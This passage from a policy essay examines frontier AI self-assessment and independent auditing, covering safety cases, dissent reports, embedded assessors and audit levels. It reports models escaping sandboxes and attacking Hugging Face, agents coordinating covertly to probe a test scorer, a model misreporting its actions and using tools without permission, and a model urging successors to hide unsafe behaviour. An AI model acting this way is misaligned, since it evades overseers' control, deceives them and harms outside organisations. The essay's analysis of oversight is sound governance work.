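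Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the "low" rating and attributes it to increased uncertainty after the incidents. Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a rating, as the calculation above shows. But readers cannot tell from a one-word rating whether Anthropic's best estimate rose, its uncertainty grew, or both.

By themselves, these words commit Anthropic to very little. The summaries attach no figure to "very low" or "low", so it is hard to say what evidence would show that Anthropic chose the wrong one. The higher rating did not prevent the release of Fable 5.1, a more capable model, less than three weeks later. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release a stronger internal model, called Model 2, but is not broadly slowing development.

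Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons commit it to more, because they determine which protections apply. The company uses two capability thresholds:

- CB-1 means that a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 means that it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

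In July, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Opus 5 met the CB-1 threshold, but treated the model as if it did. It therefore applied classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting flaws and protection against theft of the weights. With these in place, it called the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities, but found "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2. Both thresholds describe capabilities rather than risk, so a model can reach CB-1 and pose little risk if its safeguards work.

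A developer needs stronger evidence to find that a model has not reached a threshold than to find, as a precaution, that it has, because the first finding excuses the developer from further protections. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold relied partly on evidence that it was weaker than Mythos 5. In one experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 failed to complete the task in both of its runs. thezvi objects that a smart user would notice the model wasting time and correct it. This is a good objection because CB-2 concerns what a capable team could achieve with the model's help. It does not show that Opus 5 crossed the threshold, but it makes the experiment weak evidence that Opus 5 fell short.

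### Who may accept a risk to the public

A developer's board, even an honest one, is likely to accept more risk than the people exposed to it would, because the developer earns the revenue from the model while most of the loss would fall on strangers. Patients in a hospital that loses power in a cyberattack, for example, have not accepted the risk from the model that the attacker used, and may never have heard of it. A large enough catastrophe would also cost more than the company could pay in compensation.

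If tolerable risk depends on the values of society, as in Guide 51, a developer can estimate and control a risk but has no special authority to say what is tolerable. In practice, developers make that decision because they know the most about their models and can act fastest. Even the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to set acceptance criteria, gives them a large part in choosing those criteria.

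It would be better for the developer to own the risk and for a public authority to set the criterion for accepting it. Owning the risk means that a named person at the developer must act when it rises. The authority could refuse the release, a power nuclear regulators already have over plants. It would need access to the developer's evidence and enough expertise to challenge it, and it would have to weigh the benefits the public would lose if it refused.

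Only a body that sees the whole market can add up the risks from every developer. If ten developers each met the hypothetical criterion of 0.05 attacks a year and their risks did not overlap, the public could face 0.5 attacks a year, or one every two years.

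## How developers assess their own models

Frontier developers still mostly choose the criteria for their own models, gather the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. This is first-party conformity assessment, which can lead to a declaration but not a certificate. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how this process goes from a threshold to a release.

### From threshold to release

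OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

In August, OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had Critical cyber capability, and that doubt was enough to trigger its strictest security rules. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which required about 20 per cent extra computing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that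 a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

OpenAI acted before anyone had shown that Astra was dangerous, which put the burden of proof in the right place. The next step is weaker because OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it can rewrite the thresholds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it was already rewriting them that August. The Preparedness Framework is company policy, unlike OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU law.

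After confirming that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI released the model in September with a system card. The card included unflattering results, such as Astra's attempts to bypass access barriers. But a system card mainly reports evidence. Readers have to work out for themselves how those attempts fit with the decision to release the model, whereas a safety case would have to explain this.

### The written case and the dissenting report

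OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, asks for such an argument earlier, during training. OpenAI now thinks a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

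The documents should cover three technical areas:

- Alignment training is meant to keep the model from learning to misbehave, for instance by removing flawed tasks that reward cheating.
- Containment restricts what the model can reach if it misbehaves anyway.
- Monitoring detects misbehaviour in time for someone to stop it.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. This is a sensible response to evaluation awareness, although the developer still picks the level. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so an assurance case written under them does not justify using the finished model inside the company or releasing it.

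The procedure, as 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, has five main steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
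4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it holds.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that an insider writes it. An insider knows which parts of the work the team rushed, and nobody can dismiss the objections as coming from someone who has not seen the system. But the dissenter has to keep working with the people whose project the report might delay. The report's usefulness depends largely on whether OpenAI gives the job to someone senior enough to press unwelcome objections and lets them see everything.

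Giving each reviewer a veto is much stronger than a majority vote, because the head of safety can stop a run that the other reviewers want. It also leaves a record of who allowed a run to continue. The weakness is that every reviewer belongs to the same senior management. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally extend the veto to the board and to technical staff. A board veto seems better, because a board is responsible for more than the research schedule. A veto for every engineer might stop so many runs that managers would look for ways around it.

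OpenAI also ties the process to performance reviews by making the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and the response to any incident. This gives the leader a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also give them a reason to classify incidents as minor. thezvi suggests counting an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would help, because a blocked attempt is still evidence of misalignment even though containment worked. OpenAI plans to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

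Perhaps the most useful rule is that the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, so a manager with a deadline does not have to decide to stop it.

### OpenAI's process since November

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review to move to each new stage. The stages are research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment.

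The argument for safety has to change from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI does not yet know whether it can trust the model, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. Employees who later use the model can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. The sandbox then protects much less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the safety case starts as a control argument and gradually becomes a trustworthiness argument, which is harder to make. Approving the first argument therefore gives reviewers little reason to approve the second.

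A containment argument can fail quickly, as OpenAI learned on 20 September when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so OpenAI doesn't have to rely on each research team to build its own off switch.

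OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves OpenAI free to decide which determinations the advisory group sees. A firmer rule would list the decisions that always go to the board committee, starting with the release of any model at the Critical level.

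### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic organises its self-assessment around two documents instead of a case for each training run. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports assess the dangers its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced both in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, and kept this structure in version 3.4, effective 8 July.

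The roadmap's early goals were mostly about effort. Anthropic announced in April that it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which was an improvement because a company can launch a project on time without making any model safer.

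The Risk Reports are closer to a safety case, because each has to reach a conclusion about risk. They can also contain findings unfavorable to the company. The August report, for example, disclosed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which an outsider would have had great difficulty finding.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that version 3.0 promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of these reports. Version 3.2, released in April, went further. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, so the company can no longer pick a friendly reviewer entirely on its own.

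Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An earlier version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had compared three such policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment.

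Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He also points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. A commenter on his post objects that Anthropic employees had described the policy in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment and had said outsiders should hold the company to it.

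The commenter has a good point, since people may have trusted Anthropic, or gone to work there, because of that promise. Karnofsky is probably right that a company under competitive pressure would have revised the pledge when keeping it became a disadvantage. The new policy more accurately describes what Anthropic will do, but it protects the public less. A certifier could not assume under either version that the company will stop when its safeguards fall short.

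The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. thezvi objects that a company should at least try hard to do whatever it thinks every company should have to do. This objection is more convincing for measures that work without rivals' cooperation, such as outside review, than for a long pause, which may achieve little if competitors don't pause too.

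InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision did not depend on any safety incident. The delay showed restraint, but outsiders had no rule for judging whether six weeks was long enough.

### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

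Google DeepMind made safety cases part of its release procedure earlier. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it said that it reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level". The case has to show how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. DeepMind also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models could be dangerous even if no customer uses them. OpenAI's September guidelines do not cover such internal use.

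*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes DeepMind's 2025 rule that, once a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. The rule gives three councils as examples, but an outsider could not tell from it which council decides in a given case, or whether one member's objection is enough to block the plan. OpenAI's guidelines are better on this point because they identify the people who can refuse approval.

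### A model held back and a warning ignored

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

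Self-assessment worked as it should when OpenAI staff compared an unreleased model with its predecessor, found that it was less aligned, and stopped its release before any customer had it. If OpenAI had instead released the model a few weeks later with a better explanation, it would not have had to publish the results. It hopes to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all the money it had spent.

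But OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling the model, because it already had a strong product on sale in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports what it has done is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company with no interest in safety might also have held it back.

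Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would be released on time. OpenAI models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

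The Times saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring afterwards, which suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness. Acting on their warning would have delayed the release, and most of the harm from ignoring it fell on other organisations.

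One would expect a company checking its own work to be more likely to act on a fault that would annoy its customers than on one that mainly endangers other people. The difference between these two episodes fits that expectation, but two episodes are too few to establish a pattern.

The September guidelines would have given the two employees a better way to object, because the training team must answer a dissenting report and any senior reviewer could have stopped the run. However, the executives did answer the emails and said no. A formal procedure would have helped only if a senior reviewer had been willing to miss the release date.

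### Access and incentives

Self-assessment has advantages that no outside body can fully match. Employees can test a model while it is still in training, read its records and ask the people who built it why it behaves oddly. They can also act immediately, and an inspector who visits twice a year cannot replace a control that stops a model in 35 seconds. Developers also employ many of the people with the expertise needed to judge a frontier model.

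The people who assess a developer's own models have a stake in the result. A developer can produce a misleading assessment without lying, because it makes dozens of small decisions about which tests to run, how many failures to tolerate and when to stop looking, and each is easier to settle in favour of release when a competitor is about to launch. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too ...* (2026), citing Axios, reports that employees fear their leaders will put profit first. In response, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

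Internal challenge also depends on people feeling free to disagree. David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card, resigned that autumn. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he thinks the leading companies are not nearly careful enough and that fixing this requires changing their culture as well as rules and laws. Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. One was Jasmine Wang, who, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's statement that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Whatever the reason, potential dissenters may now be more cautious, and a polite dissenting report is of little use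 to the executives who have to act on it.

OpenAI argues that companies cannot solve the problem of competition alone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between companies, and the scores OpenAI has published come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

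## How independent assessors check a developer's claims

Outsiders have to trust the developer for any figure that only the developer can calculate, such as OpenAI's perplexity scores. An independent assessor can reduce the need for trust, but how far depends on what the assessor does. People use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely for three tasks that need different access and support different conclusions.

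| Task | On the footbridge | Access the assessor needs | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating tests | Loading the deck with sandbags again | The exact model version, with and without its outer safeguards, and the test materials | The reported scores are accurate for this version |
| Reviewing the argument | Reading the case and asking what it leaves out | The unredacted case, the evidence behind it and staff who can answer questions | The conclusion follows if the developer's facts are right |
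| Auditing controls | Checking whether the warden really closed the bridge on icy days | Logs, code, alerts and staff, over a long enough period | The promised safeguards worked in the period and cases examined |

Auditing a developer's controls can reveal failures that a review of its argument would miss. An auditor who compared the logs with the policy might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers months earlier. A reviewer of the argument would have read that the classifiers screened for dangerous content and had little reason to doubt it.

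Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before customers get it, and the danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can test by chatting with the model. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo hopes to do some of the work it recommends.

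Outsiders also review how developers reason about risk. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* mentions "methodology reviews", in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk went further by covering a whole argument. METR read a fuller version than the public did and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Weaknesses that did not undermine the conclusion about Opus 4 could still undermine a similar case for a more capable model.

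### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. The levels range from time-limited audits of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

- At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The auditor cannot rule out that the company left something important out. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
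- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company that is serious enough to matter.

Neither of the two highest levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to support agreements between nations. That standard is very demanding because a company could mislead an auditor without falsifying anything, by training a second model and not mentioning it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see how the company allocates its computing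 power, among other things. An auditor who can account for all the computing power can notice an undeclared training run.

They also want auditors to look at companies as well as models, because an auditor who examines only one component may misjudge the overall risk. Each finding should state its assumptions and expire automatically when any of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

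### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total.

METR's August report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their purpose is harder to establish than these counts because it depends on interpreting what they wrote.

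Three people could not read all of this in six days. Even reading for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although in their report they rated the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

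The investigators could check what an AI agent reported by reading the messages it cited. They couldn't check what it overlooked this way, so their report is better evidence of what the agents did than of what they didn't do. The report also covers only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute that count, but the six-day investigation provides little evidence about the other incidents.

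### OpenAI's four agreements

An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months and can start before an incident occurs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI says these agreements also support its commitments under a White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
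| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
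| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

In the earlier table's terms, METR's work is mostly testing, though it will also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce is reviewing part of the argument, since it will see safety case documents as well as the evaluations. Neither is auditing whether OpenAI keeps its promises, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, would come closest, but METR and OpenAI have agreed on it only provisionally and have not settled its scope.

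Apollo's assignment is the nearest to a safety case. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had proposed in October that a developer must be able to make four claims to continue safely. In the agreement with OpenAI they are roughly as follows:

1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them.
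2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The claim about internal use depends on the one about detection, because finding no attempts means little if OpenAI could have missed one. One reason to look closely is OpenAI's finding, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

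To examine these claims, Apollo is due to get relevant code and data, records of training runs, including any available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Each of the three grounds for withholding is reasonable on its own, but nearly everything about a frontier model is valuable intellectual property, so Apollo's access depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets them.

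### Redaction and attestation

Apollo may publish its own conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may therefore be able to tell readers that evidence is missing and how much that matters, without revealing the evidence.

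Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a separate rule for what assessors learn in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. If Apollo can't establish the fact and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Some rule of this kind is sensible because engineers can be mistaken, but this one lets OpenAI decide whether the public learns about a fact that only its staff can confirm.

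Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes stricter limits. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff will examine at least one such model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives don't resolve. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model, the committee could press OpenAI to act, but customers, regulators and the public would not know about the problem unless someone else disclosed it.

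Transluce also promises to publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. This safeguard is useful and takes little effort, so every assessor should adopt it.

### The dispute over scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that this part is reinforcement learning.

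Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. OpenAI did not specify what Meinke got wrong, and neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

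The two statements may be compatible. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, and Chen was talking about initial access, while Meinke meant the full scope. If OpenAI widens access in the second stage, the dispute is about timing. Otherwise, Apollo cannot do the job it announced. Records of one reinforcement learning run could help to show whether that run rewarded subversion, but not whether other models attempted subversion while employees were using them.

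Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, thinks Apollo's access is too limited to assess the four claims and expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be useful if Apollo is willing to publish it. A claim that an assessor could not check should count as unsupported in the safety case. The danger is that a press release will mention Apollo's four months inside the company but leave out what it was unable to see.

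### What the companies pledged in September

In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research interpreted the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

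OpenAI's terms in November gave assessors considerably less access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee who is worried about a training run hesitate to approach Apollo.

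Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Starting small is reasonable because an outsider with full access could leak a model's weights or be hacked. That risk justifies keeping the assessor on a company laptop, as OpenAI does, but it doesn't justify limiting whom the assessor can talk to. Altman's promise in September was also not for a limited pilot.

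GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that same month, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. It recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements include an escalation route and cover alignment and some of the monitoring. The assessments are not continuous, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which is what a certifier would most want to know.

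Anthropic made the pledge first and should face the same questions about who chose the assessors for its own programme, how long they stay, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to approve outside reviewers, which gives Anthropic a better starting point than OpenAI on who chooses them. But a review of one Risk Report is still a much weaker check than an evaluator with an employee's access can provide.

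### Three dismissals

The November terms were more controversial because the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had worked closely with outsiders. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni also took part in it.

OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, it also cites a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their open letter. The company would not discuss the details because it thought a public exchange would resolve nothing.

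Korbak and colleagues give a different account. They write that OpenAI was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in force at the time. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and that board members and executives knew about the work. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had been given for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she reported the incident within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about less readable models.

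OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. For assessors, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more. Two of the three cases involve contact with other organisations, so an employee who knows something an assessor should hear now has a reason to keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The rules on approved staff and attestation clarify the limits but also tighten them.

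Balesni later recalled that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already promised employee-like access. thezvi reports that all three now regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can say no

ISO/IEC's distinction between first and third parties helps sort the four assessors. Goodfire's work is close to first-party consulting, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can make models safer, but it should not count as independent confirmation. The other three have a better claim to be third parties because they decide what to conclude, but OpenAI selected all of them. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and chooses which employees Apollo speaks to, though Apollo can make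 suggestions.

Payment is a smaller problem for independent assessors than access, which only the developer can grant. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desk space. But refusing payment doesn't protect an assessor from losing access. An organisation that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and without access it has nothing to publish.

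In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. He finds that the standard's conflict rules do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing and, halfway through the assessment, offers him a job there at four times his salary.

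Bak-Coleman's example is a caricature, but staff do move between assessors and developers in both directions. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at AISI. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, the institute behind the assurance levels. Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce co-wrote the paper on those levels, and they might carry out the audits it calls for. So few people understand frontier models well that a ban on such moves would leave hardly anyone to assess them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include both cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A rule against discussing a job during an assessment would deal with Bak-Coleman's example and have almost no downside.

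Donations can also create conflicts of interest. When The Decoder reported on AVERI's launch, the organization had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Such donors may hold shares that would lose value after a damning audit, though Brundage suggests they may also be the people who most want such an audit. Evaluators should publish their donors' financial stakes as well as their names so that readers can judge for themselves.

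### Proposals for funding assessors

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The non-profit would be modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. In a simple payment model, every frontier developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and a separate body would choose the assessor. The developer would then have no say in the choice, and the assessor would not lose its next job over a critical report. The fund would work only if the developer also had to admit the assessor the body chose.

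Brundage expects insurers and large customers to create some of the demand for audits. A bank might refuse to buy a model that hasn't been audited, and an insurer might refuse to cover its developer. Insurers have good reason to want a strict audit, because they lose money if it is too lenient. The AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from such a market, helps fund AVERI, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. Insurers also have little reason to pay for auditing risks beyond their policy limits. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion cyberattack as in a catastrophe a thousand times worse.

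## Conformity assessment under European Union law

A law can create demand for assessments more directly than an insurer can, by making them a condition of sale. The European Union has long done this for toys, lifts and medical devices, and its AI Act of 2024 does the same for some AI systems, but not for frontier models. A separate part of the Act requires developers of frontier models to assess and report serious risks, but they do not receive a certificate or CE mark for doing so.

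### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

EU product law divides the work between legislators, engineers and inspectors. For a toy, the sequence is roughly as follows:

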